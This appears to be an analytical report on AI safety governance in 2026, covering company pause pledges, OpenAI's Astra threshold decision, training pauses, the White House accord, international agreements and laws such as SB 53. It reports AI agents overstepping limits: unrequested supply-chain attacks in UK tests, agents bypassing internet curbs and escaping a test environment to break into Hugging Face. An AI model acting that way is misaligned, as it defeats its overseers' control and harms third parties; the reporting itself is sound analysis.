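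Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He was also surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of people making important decisions because of it. The critics partly agreed with him. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also thought the company should answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

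Anthropic did not break its written rules, because they allowed it to change them. But it had encouraged people to see its promise to pause as firm, and its own statement about the British government's plans is better evidence of that than people's memories of conversations. If a company can cancel a promise before it has to keep it, the promise protects nobody when it matters most, and at best people get advance notice that they are no longer protected.

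### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical threshold

OpenAI had a written threshold for the cybersecurity danger that its GPT-6 Astra model presented. At the Critical level, its framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate protections, but did not permanently bar release.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra would reach this level, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold, and it began releasing Astra two days later.

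OpenAI planned to limit the most dangerous part of its Astra model, the full cyber capabilities, to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI described releasing everything else widely, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying ChatGPT users and developers who build on its models. It also planned to expand access to the cyber capabilities and relax the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

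The threshold led OpenAI to tell the public that Astra had reached the company's own highest danger level, pause some of the work and restrict the ability that had triggered the rule. But OpenAI still began releasing the model 27 days after the first warning. The company itself had written the threshold, found that Astra had crossed it, designed the safeguards and judged them good enough, and it was rewriting the framework during the same weeks.

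Later tests showed that safeguards also have to cover what a model does on its own initiative, which refusing users' requests may not prevent. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on, without being asked to. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. The filters might have stopped some of these attacks, so the result does not show how the public version behaves.

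### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their work that summer, which is the best evidence that companies sometimes accept costly restraint. Several of the pauses involved reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards good results.

| What the company stopped | What happened before | How the pause ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, announced 18 August | A serious incident in July involving its AI agents | After two weeks |
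| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The July incident and the warning about Astra | OpenAI started the run on 28 August |
| Anthropic: outside cyber tests and higher-risk training tasks, announced 31 August | Incidents during cyber tests of its models | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, announced by 25 September | Further incidents involving its agents | OpenAI set a condition for resuming, but no date |
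| OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Poor results in internal safety tests | OpenAI shelved the release |

*Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) give the dates of the August pauses. Both companies presented the pauses as their own decisions.

Thresholds explain only a small part of this restraint. OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra in early August because it found that the model might reach the Critical level, but most of the pauses in the table followed incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what their developers allowed. Anthropic's policy still had no cyber threshold in July 2026. It had one for AI systems that might sabotage important work, but the company planned to respond by describing the risk and its monitoring in public reports. The policy did not require the pause that Anthropic announced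 in August.

This is a weakness in the frameworks, which are supposed to make a company act before harm occurs. A company that stops after an incident may still prevent a worse one, but it has learned about the danger by causing harm.

It is harder to tell how much outside scrutiny contributed. Another company had disclosed the July incident before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. Investigations by Congress and federal regulators gave companies another reason to look careful, though some of the investigations became public only after the August pauses. Reports disagree even about the immediate cause of the September pause. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), linked it to an incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to events earlier in the summer.

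The August pauses were short, and a training pause leaves existing products on sale. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A few weeks without some kinds of training probably does not meet that standard. OpenAI's September pause was broader, and the company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI has met that condition, because it depends on the company's own confidence.

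Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was more significant, since OpenAI gave up a planned product launch. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. That is also a commercial defect, because customers that let an AI agent into their computer systems want it to follow its instructions, and OpenAI could face lawsuits if it did not. The decision shows that a leading developer will hold back a valuable model after bad test results. It is weaker evidence of how a developer would treat a model that endangers the public but works well for paying customers.

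### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day after the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. The accord has four layers of control. Each company sets up internal controls on its models, an internal team monitors their safety, an external auditor does the same, and an independent board committee reviews whether the company is complying.

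Under this arrangement, an auditor may catch something the internal team missed, and directors may hear about a problem that managers would prefer to ignore. SaferAI found internal oversight weak at many developers, so this could be a real improvement. But the company writes the controls, hires the auditor and draws the committee from its own board. None of the four layers sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be or requires a company to stop work on one.

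The accord also does not clearly cover a person who asks a model for help with a biological weapon. The White House describes controls that monitor "the alignment of models around critical areas" and keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This wording fits the incidents of that summer, in which agents accessed systems they should not have. Whether it also covers requests for help with weapons depends on the meaning of "critical areas", which officials and companies had still not fully defined in December, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

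Trump called the accord "morally binding". He had rejected calls for AI guardrails earlier that month and vowed on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI, so an accord without legal force suited his position. It also gave the companies public credit for tighter controls. However, a company could miss every deadline and face no penalty beyond bad publicity. As a broad agreement with modest terms, the accord also resembles the industry programmes that Malhotra and colleagues found to reduce demand for regulation.

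Some of the signatories had asked for much more. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

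| What signatories had asked for | What the accord contains |
|---|---|
| Mandatory national rules (OpenAI) | Voluntary commitments |
| Independent evaluators inside each company (Anthropic and OpenAI) | An external auditor hired by each company |
| Coordination on the speed of progress (Amodei, supported by Altman) | Nothing on speed |
| International cooperation (Amodei) | Six American companies |

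The accord comes closest to Amodei's proposal on outside checks, though an auditor who visits occasionally may see much less than an evaluator who works in the building. It does not address the speed of development, perhaps because the signatories disagreed about it. Two weeks earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had implied that the industry did not need to slow down, and he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. All six companies had to agree, so the accord could go only as far as the most reluctant one would accept. The companies that had asked for more could still do more on their own, but Amodei had argued that some of the necessary steps require everyone to take part.

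### What can be checked by early 2027

On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on dates.

| Deadline | Step | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor | Who the auditor is, what access it has and who else pays it, if the company discloses this |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls | Whether each company has announced one and what it covers |
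| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Whether the standards are public and define the "critical areas" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether the committee has met and who sits on it |

The last step is a weaker commitment than the others. CNA reported the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" hold the meeting by then, while IT之家 reports a firmer promise to set up the committee by that date.

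The order of the deadlines also limits what the first reviews can find. The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work with no agreed standard to audit against. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due. At their first meetings, they can establish whether the company has appointed the right people and written the right documents, but they will have little evidence yet on whether the controls work.

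The terms on which the auditors work will matter more than who they are. Anthropic's own policy sets fairly demanding conditions for the outside experts who review its risk reports. They must not have a financial interest in the company or depend entirely on such work for their income, they must collectively see nearly all of the unredacted report, and they may publish their disagreements. The December statement, as CNA reported it, set no comparable conditions for the accord's auditors. If the six contracts met Anthropic's conditions, the accord would be considerably stronger than its text. The public might never learn of an auditor's objections to a release if the auditor could report only to the managers who hired it.

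Outsiders can also check the promises that Anthropic and OpenAI made separately. By early 2027, each company should be able to name its embedded evaluators and explain what they may publish. Anthropic has promised a new risk report every three to six months and a roughly yearly review of whether it has followed its own procedures. OpenAI can show what it has changed in the framework it was rewriting in August, including whether it must still halt development when a model reaches the Critical level.

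## AI developers outside the agreed rules

Three agreements cover parts of the AI industry: the Seoul commitments of 2024, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the White House accord. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have accepted all three in full. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which are among China's strongest developers, have accepted none. Most other large developers fall in between. Meta, for example, accepted two and publicly refused the third.

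### Who has accepted which agreement

The Seoul entries below combine the sixteen names in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) with four that the UK and Republic of Korea governments added on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) identified the four as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. The EU entries follow the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as of September 2026. The accord entries come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

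| Developer | Home | Seoul commitments | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | US | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI (SpaceX) | US | Yes | Safety and Security chapter only | Yes |
| Meta | US | Yes | Refused | Yes |
| Nvidia | US | Yes, from 2025 | No | Yes |
| Amazon | US | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | US | Yes | Yes | No |
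| Mistral AI | France | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aleph Alpha | Germany | No | Yes | No |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | Yes | No | No |
| MiniMax | China | Yes, from 2025 | No | No |
| 01.AI | China | Yes, from 2025 | No | No |
| DeepSeek | China | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | China | No | No | No |
| Moonshot AI | China | No | No | No |

The last three companies in the table did not adopt the Seoul commitments. Anterola and colleagues write that all the frontier AI companies did, which is true only if those three are not counted as frontier companies.

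The accord was American, so the absence of European and Chinese developers means little, but the American absences are more interesting. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among those who attended the White House meeting and did not sign. Both companies had already accepted the other two agreements, so they are unlikely to object to safety promises in general.

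Signing also doesn't guarantee that a company will follow through. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI all promised at Seoul or later to publish a safety framework, but METR had found none from any of them by December 2025. The number of signatories isn't very informative either. The European Commission's list shrank from 28 names in April 2026 to 21 by September, as eight small firms left and one firm joined, but every large developer stayed on it.

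### The refusals in Europe

The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Companies that sign the code get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance another way.

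Meta declined to sign the EU's AI code of practice in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "legal uncertainties" and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Two weeks later, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the rest of the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Google signed the whole code but said it might slow AI in Europe and expose trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI code of practice*.

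xAI's choice is useful evidence because it separates the chapters. A company that disliked the code enough to reject two-thirds of it still accepted the part about severe risks. Meta's refusal is harder to read, since Kaplan did not single out the safety chapter, and Meta had already published a safety framework of its own.

Mark Zuckerberg later proposed the White House accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it, according to reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Meta had turned down a text that a regulator uses to check compliance, so its role in writing one that no regulator can enforce fits the claim that companies prefer lenient rules. But the accord does ask companies to monitor biological and chemical risks as well as cyber risks, a broader range than the December statement on implementing it suggested.

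A company that refuses to sign the code is still subject to the law behind it, so a Chinese developer that wants European customers has to answer to a European regulator. In late August 2026 the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. Around ten, the firms with the most advanced models, received questions about safety, and around twenty received questions about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the requests were binding and that several Chinese firms received them. The Commission has not named those firms, and a request is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

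### What restrains Chinese developers at home

DeepSeek and Alibaba are outside all three agreements in the table, but in December 2024 they were among seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu and Huawei, that signed safety commitments from the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with close ties to the government. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release by attacking them, protect their data and infrastructure, and explain what their models can and cannot do. Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments. The main difference is that the Chinese signatories did not have to name a threshold at which they would stop work.

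Chinese law is stricter than American law in some respects. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, and services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A technical standard from February 2024 requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. A government body set this limit, and almost no company's safety framework gives a figure for its own limits.

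However, the standard's test questions largely concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations and people's rights, so a model could pass and still give an expert serious help with a cyberattack. The 2023 rules also exempt research and services not offered to the public in mainland China, so they do little to restrain models that companies train for internal use or publish for users abroad.

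The closest Chinese equivalent to an American safety framework comes from a research institute. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, published a framework that sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross. The laboratory tested Chinese and American models against these limits and reported that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one. The framework shows that Chinese researchers take the same dangers seriously and use similar methods, but it doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

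The limited evidence on actual safeguards is less encouraging. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested how models responded to plainly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreak. DeepSeek's most resistant model complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. A difference this large is unlikely to come from the choice of questions alone, although the agency works for a government that competes with China and the models it tested are now old.

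### How closely outsiders follow

No one publishes a direct measure of how far outsiders are behind signatories. The usual substitute is the gap between open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service or its partners.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal tracking page, sets out a simple way to calculate it. Take the date when an open-weight model appeared, find the earliest date when any closed model had scored at least as high, and subtract. On this measure Zhipu's GLM-5.2, with an index score of 51, was 3.4 months behind, because GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60. The lag in months therefore shows how long ago closed models passed a given level, and a short lag can hide a large difference in ability.

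| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |

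Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, based its May estimate on models released since January 2026. The average difference was 8 points on its capabilities index, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate corresponded to 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change as a slight widening, and with so few leading models it may be noise.

OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 about eight months apart, so the same 8-point difference could also look like an eight-month gap. The average depends a lot on when closed models improved sharply.

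The later figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The furniture test used only 60 photos from three builds, so it is weak evidence by itself. The cyber estimate matters more because cyberattacks are among the dangers risk thresholds are meant to cover. It also agrees with the upper part of the UK institute's range. With a lag of six to seven months, a cyber ability that a closed model first showed in April 2026 would reach open-weight models in October or November. However, a similar benchmark score does not prove that an open-weight model could carry out the same attack.

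These estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, which developers cannot train for, and finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would turn four months into nearly eight. The private results could overstate the gap, however, because testers may run open models through outside providers whose versions perform worse than the originals. All of the estimates also count from a model's release. Companies use their best models internally first, and Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted some of their strongest cyber capabilities, so the gap to the most capable models is probably larger.

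Open-weight developers can also be signatories. Epoch AI's top open-weight model for cyber capability, which still trails the leading models, is GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. The company signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 under its earlier name, Zhipu.

### A twelve-month pause, worked twice

If the signatories stopped, the outcome would depend on whether outsiders advance by their own efforts or by copying the leaders, so the lag alone is not enough to predict it.

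Suppose the signatories are six months ahead of the outsiders and both groups normally advance at the same speed. On a scale of months of normal progress, the outsiders start at 0 and the signatories at 6. The signatories then stop training for twelve months. Without the pause, they would have reached 18 by the end of the year.

If outsiders advance independently, they catch up after six months and finish the year six months ahead of the paused signatories. The world's most capable model is then six months less advanced than it would have been without the pause, but an outsider has it. As long as outsiders advance independently, the delay can never exceed the signatories' original lead, however long the pause lasts. If the lead were only four months, as in Epoch AI's May estimate, the delay would be four months and the outsiders would finish the year eight months ahead.

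Now suppose that outsiders move at normal speed only while they have a better model to copy, and at a quarter of that speed once they have caught up. They still catch up after six months, but in the remaining six they advance by only 1.5, to 7.5.

| Outsiders' speed with nothing left to copy | Their lead over paused signatories after 12 months | Delay to the world's most capable model |
|---|---|---|
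| Full speed | 6 months | 6 months |
| Half speed | 3 months | 9 months |
| Quarter speed | 1.5 months | 10.5 months |
| No progress | None | 12 months |

Whether outside developers progress independently or by copying the signatories also affects who first builds a dangerous model. Suppose models become dangerous at capability level 10. Without a pause, the signatories would reach that level in month 4. With a one-year pause and independent outsiders, an outsider reaches it first, in month 10. If the outsiders copy the signatories and then slow to a quarter of normal speed, the signatories resume after the pause and reach it first, in month 16. They then have an extra year to prepare and still control the first dangerous model.

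In the second version, outsiders catch up that quickly only because they can still copy the signatories' existing models. If the signatories kept training but stopped releasing new models, followers that depend on copying would slow down once they reached the level of the last release. That would protect the signatories' lead, but it would not prevent accidents inside the companies that kept training, such as the incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026.

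These speeds are invented, and the calculation leaves out the customers, money and researchers that a paused company might lose to its rivals. If outsiders sped up as a result, the pause would achieve less.

### Whether followers copy or advance alone

The clearest evidence of copying concerns distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. If so, at least one company was following Anthropic's releases closely. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports limits on chip sales to China, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The number of exchanges also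 doesn't measure how much the resulting models improved.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1, a model trained to reason step by step, gives a better idea of what distillation can do. DeepSeek trained two copies of the same mid-sized model, one on R1's worked answers and the other through its own practice with reinforcement learning. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the first scored 72.6 per cent and the second 47.0. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was cheap and effective, but that going beyond the current limits might still take stronger underlying models and more reinforcement learning. This is close to the second calculation's assumption that followers catch up quickly and then slow down.

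DeepSeek's R1 is evidence that a developer can catch up with a rival without much direct help. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model in September 2024 but hid the model's raw reasoning, partly so that rivals could not train on it. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, having worked out much of the method for itself. DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but accepted that web pages in its training data contained some. OpenAI's success did show other developers that the approach was worth trying, and a pause would cut off that kind of help too.

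Limited access to chips slows followers whether or not they copy existing methods. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American export rules. Its success shows how far good engineering can make up for worse hardware. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money, but the ban on advanced chips. A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, and finding new methods takes more experiments than repeating a known one. Chip shortages therefore probably slow followers most once they have nothing left to copy. Nvidia has signed the Seoul commitments and the White House accord, but neither restricts which developers it may supply.

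The steady lag fits copying, because developers that copy the leaders would advance at the same speed and stay roughly the same distance behind. But this is weak evidence, because independent developers whose budgets grew as fast as the leaders' would produce the same pattern. Overall, the evidence places Chinese developers somewhere between the two cases. They are capable of real advances, but would probably slow down if the leaders stopped. Nobody has measured how much they would slow down, and the amount could change as Chinese companies get more chips.

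### How published weights escape later rules

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other developers' restraint does less to limit what people who download the weights can do. Users can remove the safety layers and, as Anterola and colleagues point out, build the model into tools that run without supervision.

Timing makes the problem worse. A model may test just below a capability threshold, then turn out to be above it a year later when someone discovers a better way of using it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can add a filter that day, but one that has published the weights can only withdraw its own copy, not change the others. A new law can reach the developer and large hosting companies, but not every copy.

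European law imposes obligations when a model is released. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that an open licence can spare a developer some of the AI Act's paperwork, unless the model poses what the law calls systemic risk.

The signatories Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI, Mistral AI and Zhipu have also published model weights. The announcement of the Seoul commitments quotes Meta promoting Llama 3 as its latest "state-of-the-art open source model", and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates describing itself as committed to open release. The commitments do not forbid publishing weights, but they require a signatory to apply its own threshold first, and several signatories had not published one.

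Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a hostile user might. The retrained model stayed below OpenAI's High threshold in both fields. This was a good test, and other developers could copy it. OpenAI also compared the retrained model with open-weight models that were already available, including Chinese ones, and concluded that it added little to what they could do. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and in this case releases by developers outside the agreed rules helped to justify a release by a signatory.

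Publishing weights also has benefits. Researchers can study the models, and users do not depend on a company that may raise its prices or change its rules. The largest open-weight models also need several expensive chips to run, which limits some of the danger. This is an obstacle for a lone amateur, but an organised criminal group can rent the chips by the hour.

### Whether foreign rivals make restraint futile

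In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win global dominance, and that the United States should therefore develop it as fast as possible. When Vice-President JD Vance was asked in May 2025 whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause. Anthropic gave a more general version of Vance's reason when it withdrew its promise to pause.

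Andreessen invests in AI companies and would profit from fewer rules, but his argument does not depend on his financial interest. The first calculation above supports part of the argument. If outsiders are six months behind and advance independently, they would take the lead during a long pause by the signatories alone.

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding answered this argument in *Foreign Affairs*, also in June 2023. They argued that American regulation would not let China overtake the United States, because Chinese developers were well behind, depended on foreign research and hardware, and faced burdensome rules at home. The first point is now out of date, since the gap has narrowed to months. The evidence on distillation and chips suggests that the point about dependence has held up better.

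Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in October 2026 that countries that do not want to regulate AI will soon return to the idea, because without limits they risk very serious incidents, TVN24 reported. China's rules on public AI services partly support her claim. But she was defending the EU's own law, and China's control over what chatbots say about politics does not show that it would be willing to slow its developers down.

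The argument that pausing would let foreign rivals get ahead is weakest for short pauses. OpenAI's and Anthropic's training pauses in August 2026 lasted a few weeks, while even the lowest estimate of open-weight developers' lag is three months, so none of those developers could have overtaken them in that time. The rivals close enough to benefit were other American companies, most of which had signed the same agreements. Competition from China is therefore a poor reason to refuse a one-month pause, unless the company expects the pause to stretch to a year.

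Many of the measures in the safety frameworks do not require a company to pause development. Better protection of model weights and stricter account checks make copying harder, which slows followers down. Filters on dangerous requests drive away some customers but need not slow research. These measures are less useful if a criminal can download a similar model six months later, but how much less depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, a developer can give defenders early access so that they can repair the flaws its model finds before an open-weight model can find them. Six months is enough time to repair many flaws, though not to replace the old equipment that runs some hospitals and power stations. In biology, there is seldom anything comparable to repair, so a six-month delay mainly postpones the danger.

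## What binding law changes, and what it does not reach

Governments can now punish some AI companies for breaking safety rules, but in the United States the companies still write most of those rules. A law is also hard to enforce against a developer that has no offices, customers or money where the law applies.

### Who sets the threshold under each law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the framework must describe how the developer defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but not how probable it must be before the risk becomes unacceptable. It also doesn't require a company to stop work on a dangerous model.

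SB 53 is firmer about marginal risk. It disregards dangerous information from a model only if the public can already find much the same information from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't use this exception by pointing to what a rival's model reveals.

| Law | Who sets the risk threshold | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | The developer | The Attorney General, who can sue |
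| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | A state office that supervises developers |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The developer, under requirements similar to California's | Independent auditors, every year |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | The developer, but the European Commission can find its safeguards inadequate | The Commission, which can test models itself |

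New York nearly set a limit of its own. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a court could have decided what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a final version without the ban in March 2026. Companies still face closer supervision under this law than under California's. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new research centre will help the state review their frameworks, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

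Illinois adds independent compliance audits, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains. These audits can catch a company that skips a test it promised to run, but they do much less to fix a lenient threshold, because a company that fully follows a lenient framework is still compliant.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks. Under the code of practice, a company still decides which risks are acceptable, but it must justify that decision to the Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

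In California the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company it covers. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million before the bill passed, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of the computing power a model used. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the limits as 10 per cent of that cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that used $500 million of computing power, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $50 million.

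Legislators sometimes set the limits themselves. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. This limit was easier to set than one on catastrophic risk, because legislators could name a product that nobody should sell. To limit catastrophic risk, they have to judge how much danger to accept from a product that is otherwise useful.

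### How fines can reward vague promises

Suppose one company promises to test its models every three months, another promises to test them "as appropriate", and both go five months without a test. The first has broken its framework and could face a fine, while the second can argue that it has done nothing wrong. The first company's lawyer would therefore probably recommend switching to the vaguer wording.

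The incentive grows with the number of firm promises. If a framework contains 40 of them and each has a 5 per cent chance of being broken in a year, the company should expect two violations and up to $2 million in fines. With four, the expected fines fall to at most $200,000. Either sum is small for a frontier developer, so the publicity and legal work would probably matter more than the fine.

SB 53 limits this problem a little. A framework must cover ten subjects, though it can cover all of them in vague language. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

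OpenAI's experience shows the risk of making specific promises. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of releasing three models without assigning any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The accusation was possible only because OpenAI had made a promise that outsiders could check. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said of the companies, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

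OpenAI tested the same models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic had also published a separate SB 53 compliance framework in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Keeping two documents lets a company put modest promises in the one the law clearly covers and ambitious ones in the other. Courts would have to decide whether SB 53 also covers the more ambitious document.

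There isn't yet good evidence that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened theirs in August and September 2025, before the governor signed the bill, although it was already under debate. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, but gave reasons other than the law. OpenAI's legal framework also covers loss of control over AI systems, which, according to the Midas Project, its Preparedness Framework does not assess. The legal framework's four categories are the same as those in the EU code, so European rules may have led OpenAI to write down more than it would have otherwise.

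A regulator that can reject a framework for lacking detail can weaken companies' incentive to be vague. The Commission has some power to do this, and New York's reviews may also discourage vagueness. California's Attorney General is mostly limited to what the company wrote.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The largest case so far concerns a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI over it on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during testing, broke its own internal policies and missed earlier signs that agents had escaped.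 It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices in question, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI developer has found. It also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

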